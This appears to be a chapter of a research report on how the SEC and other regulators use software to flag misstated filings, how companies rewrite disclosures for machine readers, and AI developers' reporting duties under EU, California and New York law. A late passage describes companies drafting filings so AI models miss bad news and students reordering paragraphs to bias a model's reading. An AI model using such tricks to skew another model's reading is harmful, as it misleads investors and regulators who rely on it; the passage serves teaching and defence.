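Analysts, short sellers and others account for much of the rest. No single group dominates. Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check the accounts, together found about one case in six. The same researchers later estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light. If so, the SEC was the first to expose roughly 2% of all frauds.

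Access to information and money seem to explain much of the pattern. Employees often know what happened, but speaking up often damages their careers. In 82% of the cases where the study could name the employee, that person had lost the job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. In healthcare, where a person who reports fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that paying for tips may do more to uncover fraud than a better score would.

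All of these figures predate the tools, so they are only a baseline. Even if a newer count gave the SEC a larger share, the tools might not be the reason, because the agency began its own program of paying whistleblowers in 2011, around the time it was building the Accounting Quality Model. The count also leaves out CIRA's most plausible benefit, which is helping staff pick the one serious tip out of a hundred, since a study like this credits the employee who sent the tip.

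### What the case records leave out

The SEC publishes an order when a flag leads to a penalty, and it may credit its analysts. If it instead writes to the company, accepts the explanation and closes the file, it publishes nothing that would let anyone count the inquiry. By mid-2018 the SEC had questioned at least ten companies about their EPS, and by early 2023 it had announced at least five cases. The success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because ten was a minimum, the SEC may have questioned many more companies afterward, and the five penalized companies may not have been among the first ten. The rate could be a few percent.

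The SEC could publish how many flags each tool produced in a year, how many led staff to contact a company, and how many of those ended in a corrected filing or a penalty. Publishing these numbers would not reveal a tool's formula or identify a company.

Frauds that no tool flagged are harder to count, but the SEC could start with records it already has. For every accounting case that began with a tip, it could look up how CIRA had ranked the company in the year before the tip arrived. This would be more informative than another successful case. If most of the companies ranked near the top, CIRA was finding the same frauds as employees, but sooner, and staff should have been reading its lists. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, CIRA had missed them.

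Even that would cover only the frauds that somebody eventually reported.

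## Surveys and audits of regulators

The SEC's Office of Inspector General can read the agency's files, while outsiders see only the letters and penalties that result from the agency's work. In an August 2025 audit, the office checked whether staff choose filings to review based on risk and whether they review every company as often as the law requires.

### How SEC staff choose what to review

The staff meet the legal minimum of one review per company every three years. That takes about 2,470 reviews a year, and they averaged about 3,350 in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Roughly 880 reviews a year, or a quarter of the total, therefore went beyond the minimum. A risk score matters most for these, because a company due for its three-year review gets one whatever its score.

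The staff read "once in three years" as one review in any three consecutive government fiscal years, which run from October to September, so almost four years can pass between reviews. If they reviewed Norwick in October 2022, the first month of fiscal 2023, they could wait until September 2026, the last month of fiscal 2026. A review covers the latest annual report and anything filed since, so the annual reports Norwick filed in March 2023, 2024 and 2025 would get no review of their own.

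The auditors were more critical of how staff choose the extra reviews. Only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded its reasons. The internal guidance had been a draft since May 2017, and it covered only market value, one of the six factors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Nobody had written down, for example, how much share price volatility counts or which data to use.

The choices may have been sound despite the missing records. The program's leaders told the auditors that office managers have long experience of judging risk, and about 68% of the staff who answered a survey knew why they reviewed some companies more often than the law requires. But without records, any scoring program is hard to evaluate. If nobody records whether staff picked Selby because of a score, a tip or a manager's hunch, nobody can tell later whether the score found better cases than the hunches did.

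The auditors also checked whether staff had recorded how much of each report they had decided to read. Staff had done so for only about 40% of the 43 reviews in the sample. This figure is rough because the auditors picked the reviews by judgment. Two offices, one for energy and transportation and one for life sciences, completed no full reviews of annual reports in two years.

In 2022 a contractor recommended using machine learning and artificial intelligence to assign filings to staff, screen registration statements from companies that had filed them before, and document reviews. By June 2025 many of these proposals were still under consideration, though staff said they had taken some steps. None of these tasks involves looking for misstatements, so even full adoption would mostly have saved time.

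Of the 109 staff who answered the auditors' survey, 24 (22%) said the filing process could be automated in whole or in part, and the rest said no or didn't know. About 60% of the staff who received the survey didn't answer it. When asked for an explanation, 49 people gave examples of tasks to automate, about twice as many as had said automation was possible. Some of them probably thought the first question was about replacing reviewers.

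The SEC accepted all three of the audit's recommendations. It promised to settle its reading of the law by November 2025, to consider a plan for handling staff losses by December 2025, and to make staff record why they chose each extra review by February 2026. It also said it would decide whether staff still needed to set a scope for each review, so it may have dropped that step instead of documenting it. The Inspector General closes a recommendation only after verifying the work. All three deadlines have passed, but the audit was published before them, so it can't show whether the SEC did what it promised.

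### Who answered the surveys

Surveys cover many more regulators than an audit can, but in much less depth. IOSCO (2026), the international organization of securities regulators, published its first suptech survey in June 2026. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a research group at the University of Cambridge, surveys financial regulators of every kind and published its results in the *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) and a 2025 edition. Wellington and Resch give the 2025 edition's headline count in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*. Prenio (2024) surveyed members of a suptech network run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in *Peering through the hype*. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* provides a smaller comparison.

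| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO | Early 2025 | 49 securities regulators | Most use mid-level technology, supported by transaction data |
| Cambridge SupTech Lab, 2024 | 2024 | 127 financial authorities | Of those with a tool, 66% use it to check the soundness of banks and similar firms, 43% to supervise securities |
| Cambridge, 2025 | 2022 to 2025, pooled | 312 financial authorities | 197 have at least one tool in use |
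| Prenio | February and March 2024 | 32 authorities | 72% have a tool they call successful, 53% one they call critical |
| Central Banking | 2025 edition | 33 supervisors | 21 use suptech |

The IOSCO group is the most relevant to company filings. Its 49 members oversee more than 75% of the world's securities markets by value, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026).

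The Cambridge count of authorities with live tools rose from 54 in 2022 to 171 in 2024 and 197 in 2025, but these figures may overstate the speed of adoption. Only 139 authorities answered in 2024, so that year's total must include answers from other years or data from other sources. The 2024 report drew on 228 authorities over three years, according to Cambridge SupTech Lab's newsletter *The SupTech Pulse* (issue 16). The 2025 report drew on 312 over four years, according to Lehtmets (2025) in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. If both counts come from these pools, the share of authorities with a live tool fell from 75% to 63% while the number rose.

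Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports that the share did rise in richer countries, from 75% in the 2024 report to 85% in the 2025 one. Some of these changes probably reflect differences in who responded. The 2024 summary describes a steadily narrowing gap between advanced and emerging economies, but its figures show the gap widening from 19 points in 2022 to 25 in 2023, then narrowing to 17 in 2024. The lab also adopted a narrower definition of suptech in 2024, which makes comparison with earlier years harder.

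### What "deployed" means, and for which work

Gambacorta and colleagues used answers from 112 authorities to the 2024 Cambridge survey to study why some authorities adopt more tools than others. They distinguish three stages. A proof of concept tests whether an idea is technically possible, a working prototype shows what the tool would look like, and a deployed tool is fully operational within the authority's supervisory work. Each authority reported the stage it had reached for each of 104 possible uses. The average authority had deployed tools for about seven of them.

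Only one of the eight uses listed under capital markets is finding poor market disclosure. The others include spotting insider trading and market manipulation. Two uses elsewhere on the list cover misleading disclosures to consumers and climate disclosures. The paper gives no separate figure for any of these three disclosure uses. Central banks and banking supervisors make up about 80% of the sample, and some of the other 23 authorities supervise insurers. The number that read company filings is probably somewhat higher than this breakdown suggests, because the paper groups regulators that oversee several industries with the banking supervisors.

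The other surveys also don't show how many regulators monitor company disclosures by machine. The Cambridge figure of 43% covers all securities supervision, including trading. IOSCO's announcement ranks investor protection and capital markets supervision as the most developed areas, without separating company filings from trades, and its reference to transaction data suggests that trades account for much of the activity. The total of 197 authorities is therefore not a count of regulators that monitor disclosures by machine, who could be a small fraction of it.

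Much of what regulators have deployed is also quite basic. Of the 21 suptech users in the Central Banking survey, 20 use it to collect and validate data, which is closer to EDGAR's format checks than to a fraud score. In the 2024 data, five of the 76 authorities that answered the question on AI had fully deployed it, and another 26 were exploring or piloting it. These figures are old for AI, and the current ones are almost certainly higher.

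Staff may not use a tool even after it is deployed. In Prenio's survey, 72% of authorities said they assessed whether their tools had succeeded, and all of those reported at least one success. Almost all judged success partly by how much staff used the tool, while only a small minority used the number of problems it found. Prenio concludes that most tools are meant to make supervision more efficient rather than more effective. The respondents belonged to a network for sharing suptech experience, so they were probably more enthusiastic about suptech than most authorities.

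In the Cambridge survey, 82% of respondents considered suptech effective in helping them detect and reduce risks. If few authorities count the problems their tools find, most of those answers reflect opinion rather than measured results.

Prenio's interviews suggest that some tools never become part of daily work because supervisors have little enthusiasm for a tool that adds a step to their job, or because the tool needs a specialist to run it. A ranked list of suspicious companies might find more misstatements than a program that fills in the ratios SEC staff already calculate by hand, but the list would add a step to their work and the program would not.

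Data problems are often an obstacle too. *High expectation but low integration* (2026), another BIS survey, found that almost half of supervisory authorities still had fragmented information systems and only a few had fully integrated ones. The World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* reports that weak data governance is a barrier for 38% of regulators in the 2025 Cambridge report. XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026) reports that almost 60% of the smaller securities regulators in the IOSCO survey singled out data strategy as what makes suptech possible. XBRL International promotes a data format, so it has an interest in that finding.

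Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with a dedicated suptech unit had about 6.5 more deployed tools than others. The unit may have produced the tools, or an authority with many tools may have set up a unit to run them. Having just one written strategy, for data, digital transformation or suptech, was associated with eight or nine fewer deployed tools, which is more than the average authority has. Having all three was associated with more than 20 extra. Differences this large in a sample of 112 make the exact numbers doubtful, though it is plausible that a single strategy document achieves little.

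### What regulators gain from finding misstatements

Poor data and awkward software only partly explain why regulators make little use of these tools. Regulators' staff and leaders also have reasons to prefer some kinds of work over others. Most of the evidence on this concerns the SEC.

The SEC must review every company at least once every three years, which encourages it to focus on coverage. It can show Congress that it reviewed every company, but the Inspector General's audit contains no comparable figure for the misstatements those reviews caught or missed. The Inspector General checked how often the SEC did reviews and whether the paperwork was in order, but not whether the reviews found errors.

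Staff losses leave less room for reviews beyond those the duty requires. In 2025, 27 of the program's 299 employees left or agreed to leave, and management put the loss at about 10%. If reviews fell by the same proportion, to about 3,010 a year, the duty would still require 2,470 of them. The extra reviews would drop from about 880 to 550, or almost 40%, so the cuts would fall mainly on the reviews that staff choose by risk. The duty is still worth having, because it makes staff review companies that software would score as safe.

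Limited budgets have a similar effect. SEC staff must also deal with share offerings and mergers, which can't wait. They screened 9,531 such filings in fiscal 2023 and 2024 and reviewed 3,352 of them. *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) found that the quality of comment letters on annual reports fell when an unexpected rush of these filings arrived. An agency in that position gains most from software that saves time on compulsory work, because a fraud score gives it more companies to investigate without the staff to investigate them. In the IOSCO survey, 92% of authorities named efficiency as a reason for adopting suptech, which fits this account, though efficiency is also the easiest reason to give.

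Half the authorities in the IOSCO survey have a dedicated budget for supervisory technology (suptech), and the share is higher among smaller and emerging-market regulators.

Enforcement staff also have reason to prefer cases they can win cheaply. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) found that the SEC is more likely to investigate companies near its offices. Distance has nothing to do with guilt, so nearby cases probably cost less or staff hear more about local companies. Choosing strong cases is sensible for an agency with limited funds, and the Yorkville case shows what a weak one costs everybody. But it means staff will pursue a flag that comes with documents before a flag on a larger fraud that would take years to prove.

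Many SEC lawyers later join firms that defend companies against the SEC, so they might go easy on future clients. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, following the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on accounting cases. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later left for such firms, perhaps because a tough record shows a future employer that they are good at the job. But the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Overall, this is evidence against the idea that these career moves make the SEC softer in the cases it brings, though the study can't show which cases lawyers avoided.

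The findings on political pressure seem to conflict. Correia (2014), in *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, found that companies with long-standing political ties, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC Captured?*, studied comment letters and found that connected companies were more likely to receive them, and that their reviews raised more issues and involved more senior staff. They concluded that their results were inconsistent with companies having captured the SEC.

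Both findings could be right. A comment letter costs a connected company little, so it has little reason to resist one. An enforcement case can cost it millions, which makes it worthwhile to call a senator. Senior staff may also take extra care over companies likely to complain. An automated scoring program that ignores lobbying would flag a connected company as readily as any other, but officials would still decide whether to bring the case.

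Political priorities can also change how much an agency reviews. The auditors linked the recent staff cuts to executive orders. They also noted that the SEC plans to make it easier for companies to raise money, which could lead to more share offerings and leave staff less time for extra reviews of annual reports.

### How far to trust regulators' own accounts

Regulators' answers are most believable when they are unflattering. An authority gains nothing by admitting that its systems are fragmented, that none of its tools is critical to its work, or that it has no dedicated suptech budget. In the 2024 Cambridge survey, 32% of authorities said they had no such budget. Claims of success deserve less weight, especially since authorities with successes to report may be more likely to answer.

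Survey results also depend on who responds. Senior staff typically complete the Cambridge survey, and they may not know how often reviewers use a particular tool. Only 4% of authorities in the IOSCO survey named staff redundancy as a barrier to suptech, but SEC reviewers, when asked directly, insisted that software could not replace them.

The SEC is an example of how little a survey can reveal. It regularly uses CIRA and its dashboards, so it would count as having deployed suptech under any of these definitions, even when its guidance on choosing filings was in its eighth year as a draft. The auditors could request and read the guidance, which is how they learned that it was still a draft.

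Records of what happened after supervisors acted are better evidence than surveys or audits. Gambacorta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, which found that supervisory scrutiny reduces banks' risk-taking even without formal enforcement. The effect may be weaker outside banking, because banks give their supervisors far more information than listed companies give the SEC.

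The Inspector General could also measure directly how much the SEC's reviews miss. A second team could review, say, 100 annual reports that staff had already cleared (about 3% of a year's reviews), without knowing the first team's conclusions. The auditors could then count the problems that only the second team found.

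## Studies of how companies respond to monitoring

Reviews may also change what companies report, so counting the problems they miss would not measure the full effect of reviews. A company that expects scrutiny may report more honestly, or it may hide the same misconduct better.

### A model of the decision to misreport

Selby's managers are deciding whether to count the pumps in the warehouse as sold. Doing so would gain the company G, for example through a cheaper loan. With probability p somebody catches Selby, and it loses L in fines, legal costs and lost business. Its expected loss is p × L, so managers who care only about money will misreport when

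G > pL.

Suppose L is $20 million and p is 6% without any software. Misreporting is then profitable for any company that would gain more than $1.2 million from it. If a regulator adopts a program that flags 60% of misstated filings, and the regulator's staff prove one in ten of the flagged cases, the program catches 6% of the companies that would otherwise have escaped. This raises p to 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06, or 11.6%.

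Next, companies work out what the program looks for. A company can spend $0.3 million on accountants' time to spread an invented sale across several items. The program then flags only 20% of such filings, which lowers p to 7.9%.

| | p | Expected penalty, $ million | Cost of disguise, $ million | Misreporting pays if G exceeds, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 6% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
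| Program with a secret formula | 11.6% | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Program with a known formula | 7.9% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

If companies learn the formula, about 40% of the extra deterrence is lost. That share depends on how much it costs a company to disguise a sale by spreading it. If this cost more than about $0.75 million, no company would do it, and the program would deter as many companies with a public formula as with a secret one.

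Deterrence depends on the p that managers believe, which may be far from the true one. A program that no company has heard of can catch frauds but won't deter any. G and L can also look different to managers than to the company. In the five EPS cases, the executives paid only $350,000 in total, a small fraction of their companies' penalties, so a finance chief with a large bonus at stake might take a risk that is bad for shareholders. Plenty of managers would refuse to commit fraud however large the gain, and the model doesn't cover honest mistakes.

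### Writing for investors' machines

The best evidence that companies adapt to software that reads their disclosures comes from research on the software investors use. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) measured how many machines read each company's filings and tested whether the company changed its writing in response.

The researchers used EDGAR's public logs, which recorded each download and the internet address behind it until mid-2017. They classified an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day or belonged to a known web crawler. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39% of all downloads to 78%. For each new filing, they predicted machine readership from downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters.

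When a company had about six times as many machine downloads (one standard deviation), the first profitable trade in its shares came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after a filing. A download doesn't prove that a program read the document, but the faster trades are consistent with it. Such companies also formatted their filings so that programs could read them more easily, for instance by marking off tables from text, which helps a regulator's software too.

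The change in wording was more worrying. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published their finance word list as an alternative to the Harvard dictionary, and investors began using it in their programs. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list after 2011, without a similar drop in their use of the Harvard words.

In a sample of about 158,500 filings from 2004 to 2016, a company with six times as many machine downloads as another cut its share of listed words by 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points more after 2011. A cut of that size would remove about 40 of the 652 negative words in Norwick's report. Use of the Harvard words did not fall, and in one version of the test it rose slightly, which suggests that companies replaced listed words with unlisted synonyms. Companies with many machine readers and companies with few had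 followed the same trend until 2011 and diverged afterwards. The 2011 date is not quite exact, because a draft of the word list had been online since 2009, but hardly anyone had cited it before 2011.

Cao and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT classifies whole sentences, so swapping single words is much less likely to change the result. The download logs had ended by then, so the researchers instead measured machine readership by the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. They also used the supply of people with IT degrees in the states where its investors were based, which a company can hardly influence. On both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors cut the share of negative sentences in their management's discussion more than others did after 2018. The data on investors ended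 in 2019, so this result depends on a single year of filings after BERT's release.

The same pattern appeared in speech. Across some 43,000 recorded earnings calls, managers of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive to voice-analysis software, even after the researchers accounted for the companies' results.

The model roughly predicts which companies changed most. The drop in listed words was about a third larger among the quarter of companies with the greatest need for outside finance, which have more to gain from a good impression, though this difference is only marginally significant. The drop was 40% smaller in the industries with the highest risk of lawsuits, where a misleading report costs more.

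Cao and colleagues traced the heaviest downloaders to hedge funds and banks, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. They searched only among investors, so they could not have identified a regulator, and the study offers no direct evidence of how companies respond to a regulator's software. Companies also have different incentives with regulators than with investors. A positive report may attract buyers, but regulators don't reward a positive tone, so a dishonest company that expects the SEC to score its filing would try to make the filing look ordinary.

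The result is still a concern for regulators, because a regulator using the same public tools reads text that companies have already adjusted for investors. The words that companies cut most after 2011 include "restatement", "misstatement", "inquiry" and "alleged", which an investigator might well search for. They appeared 10% to 35% less often in 2012–2016 than in 2004–2010. Some of that drop probably reflects recovery from the financial crisis, although the study's main result held when the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and dismissed chief executives.

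### After a comment letter

In 2004 the SEC announced that it would start publishing its comment letters, and researchers have used this change to study the letters' effects. In a study summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal collected letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013, using freedom of information requests to get the unpublished ones.

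The study's main measure was how strongly a company's share price reacts when it announces profits that differ from expectations. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the figures more believable. The researchers compared the 360 days before and after each review began, then compared published reviews with unpublished ones. The reaction was about 10% stronger after published reviews, with no substantial change after unpublished ones. After published reviews, companies also had lower discretionary accruals, were less likely to restate their financial statements, and wrote longer explanations.

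The effect was stronger where a company had large, attentive shareholders or where the letter raised more serious points. This suggests that much of the effect came from investors reading the letters and pressing managers to respond. Other accounting reforms from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were taking effect at about the same time, so some of the effect attributed to publication may be due to them.

Publication may also have changed the SEC's own behavior. In *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort*, Guo and Tian (2023) found that staff reviewed more filings afterwards, read more documents for each and finished sooner. Reviewed filings became more likely to lead to a letter and less likely to need a restatement. Guo and Tian note that public scrutiny can instead make regulators more lenient, because they want to avoid confrontation.

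Letters affect what companies write about as well as how they report profit. *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures* found that companies expanded their discussion of climate risks in annual reports after the SEC sent them letters about climate change in 2021 and 2022, especially if their share price had fallen when the letter became public.

Companies that received no letter also changed their reports. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that these companies rewrote more of their risk factors from one year to the next after the SEC had questioned the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the leader, they also added more details specific to their own business. A letter to Norwick might therefore improve Selby's risk factors. Auditors can also spread the effect, since they see their clients' letters before the public does. *The spillover effect of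 SEC comment letters through audit firms* suggests that auditors who had seen such letters pushed other clients to write down goodwill, the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought, when it had lost its value.

In the model, a published letter raises p for everyone on the letter's subject. It may lower p on other subjects, because staff have limited time. Mayew (2020) studied SEC letters that asked companies about their dealings with countries the US lists as state sponsors of terrorism. These letters were less likely to mention accounting, and the SEC was more likely to miss an accounting error when it sent one. Letters about other risk factors did not have this effect. A company that noticed the SEC's interest in terrorism could reasonably have concluded that its accounts would get less scrutiny than usual. A flag could have a similar effect if staff read the flagged item and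 skim the rest.

### Should the criteria be secret?

The SEC keeps some of its criteria for choosing filings secret. In the model, if it published a score, anyone with the formula could keep changing a draft until it passed. According to press reports cited by Cao and colleagues, some companies' investor relations departments already test drafts on software to see how it will score them. Duro and colleagues raise a similar worry about publishing comment letters, since a company could infer the SEC's priorities from its rivals' letters and break rules in other areas. IESE, the business school where two of them work, compares publishing the letters to police releasing photos of suspects, which may bring in help from the public but may also warn the culprits.

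Secrecy makes an agency less accountable, because outsiders who can't see how a program chooses companies can't check whether it spares the well-connected ones. According to Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits*, Hutton, Shu and Zheng studied SEC letters and company data from 1997 to 2015 and found that the agency was less open to political influence once its letters were public.

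Honest companies also have to guess what will trigger a flag. If Norwick knew that a jump in unpaid sales would trigger one, it could explain in its annual report that housing developers pay after three months, and staff could clear the flag without sending a letter. Because it doesn't know, it can either wait for the letter or fill the report with explanations of everything that might look odd.

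The comment-letter studies only partly settle this. On the whole, their results favor openness, but they test only what happens when the SEC publishes its questions after a review ends, not what happens when a regulator publishes the formula it uses to pick companies for review.

Whether a regulator publishes a criterion should probably depend on the easiest way for companies to satisfy it. The easiest way to pass a check that totals add up is usually to make them add up, so publishing such checks does little harm and helps companies fix their own mistakes. The easiest way to pass a check that counts certain words is to use synonyms, so publishing the word list makes the check useless. The F-score falls in between, because Selby could disguise its invented sale but would struggle to hide its growth.

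A regulator could publish the general subjects it cares about and each program's error rates, keep the weights secret, and let an inspector general test them. It could also review some companies at random, so that a company that has learned the formula still risks review.

### Filings drafted with language models

Companies now write disclosures with the same kind of software that is used to analyze them. According to *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025), ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI for first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings. AI use also spread quickly in press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-written text on one distribution service, Newswire, peaked at over 25% by late 2023.

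The evidence on whether AI-generated text makes disclosures worse is mixed. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US companies' risk factors between 2019 and 2024. The study found that AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company, and share prices reacted less to them. For the rise to be only 38%, the detector must have classed many sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed. Most of those were probably boilerplate written by people, and some of the later ones may be too.

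*More Than Human* suggests the opposite. In earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, it found that AI-written remarks were associated with larger share price reactions to results and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI text. Both studies could be right, since a chatbot can help a chief executive communicate more clearly and can also produce a fluent paragraph about risk that would suit any company. But the finding about managers' incentives is a reason not to use signs of AI writing as a fraud flag, since the flag might pick out the more honest managers.

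Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, but it gives no count of them. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has his students try something similar by reordering a filing's paragraphs without changing any words. This can be enough to get a more favorable answer because some models pay less attention to the middle of a long document. Another group of students then tries to undo the bias. A regulator could defend against reordering by having its program read each section separately.

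Researchers have also tried to measure how far companies write for AI readers. For *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini graded 80 management's discussions from 20 large companies. The author concludes that regulators now have the tools to detect manipulation, which is a lot to claim from 80 documents. A high score shows that a text resembles what these models treat as machine-friendly writing. Without known cases of manipulation for comparison, nobody can say how often a high score would be a false alarm.

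Companies can respond to monitoring by disclosing less, which is harder to detect than a change in wording. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that companies with more AI readers cut their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers' explanation is that AI tools sometimes make things up, so investors trust each disclosure a little less and are less likely to notice when a company stays silent. Investors processed information faster, but the study found no net gain in its quality. Software that scores what companies write would miss the drop in disclosure unless it also tracked what each company used to write.

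### Better reporting or better concealment

Suppose the SEC asks both Norwick and Selby why their customers take so long to pay. In its next report, Norwick adds a paragraph about selling to housing developers. Selby adds one about offering generous terms to new distributors, but those distributors don't exist. Both reports are now longer and more specific, investors trust both companies' profits a little more, and neither company restates its accounts. Both have therefore improved by most of the measures in these studies, even though Selby's explanation is false.

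Lower accruals have the same problem. Selby could lower its accruals by no longer inventing sales, or by lending money to a friendly firm that uses it to "buy" the pumps. The loan would turn the unpaid bill into cash and also lower Selby's F-score. A fall in restatements may mean that companies made fewer errors or that fewer were found. A company that drops the word "declined" may have had a better year or may only be avoiding the word.

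To tell these apart, researchers would need facts that the company doesn't control, such as those provided by the new auditors who took over Arthur Andersen's clients. They could look at companies that had to change auditors for reasons that wouldn't concern the SEC, such as an audit firm closing, and check whether those that had recently received a comment letter had fewer hidden misstatements. They would have to limit the comparison to companies whose three-year review had simply come due, since the SEC chooses its extra reviews partly by risk. If the companies with letters had just as many hidden misstatements as the others, the letters had mainly improved the writing.

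## What AI developers report, and how complete and prompt the reports are

Companies that build large AI models must now report on themselves too, mostly about the dangers of their products rather than their finances. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set most of these duties. The first two are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who must report what

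The AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such risk. The two state laws cover "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Some capable models may be trained with too little computing to reach the threshold.

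| Law and largest fine | Report | Goes to | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Summary of training data | Everyone | On release | Public |
| | Technical documentation, including training compute | AI Office | On request | Confidential |
| | Safety framework and report on each risky model (code of practice) | AI Office | By release | Mostly confidential |
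| | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Confidential |
| California SB 53: $1 million per violation | Safety framework | Everyone | Changes within 30 days | Public |
| | Transparency report on each model | Everyone | By release | Public |
| | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Confidential |
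| | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Confidential |
| New York RAISE Act: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Safety framework and transparency reports | Everyone | As in California | Public |
| | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Department of Financial Services | Quarterly | Confidential |
| | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Confidential |

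In both California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California entries follow the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The New York deadlines come from National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, which adds that large developers must register with the state. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

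Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that didn't sign must still submit the reports the Act requires.

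For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that size has little reason to fear the California fine, so bad publicity and lawsuits probably do more to make it report honestly. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report critical incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

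SB 53 most resembles securities law in its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks, and fines developers that don't follow them. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Because these rules make a company's promises enforceable, they give it a reason to promise less. But a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version with a justification, so anyone who saves each version can see what it dropped.

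The law lets developers decide most of what their disclosures contain. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and the security of unreleased models, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The transparency report need only summarize the risk assessments and their results. It doesn't have to state the model's training compute, even though that number determines whether the law applies.

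Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes fast, provided that governments build the capacity to verify companies' claims. Governments are only starting to build that capacity. Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California recently passed a law on independent verification bodies, and in November a group advising the governor recommended mandatory outside testing at every stage of development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

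Congress has passed no law that replaces these rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating some of them as overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, though one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have frozen state rules for three years, required audits every six months and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress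 in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the state laws look safer than they did in the summer.

### How complete the published documents are

Researchers were grading developers' documents before most of these duties existed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data and how much computing power they used. The average score in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

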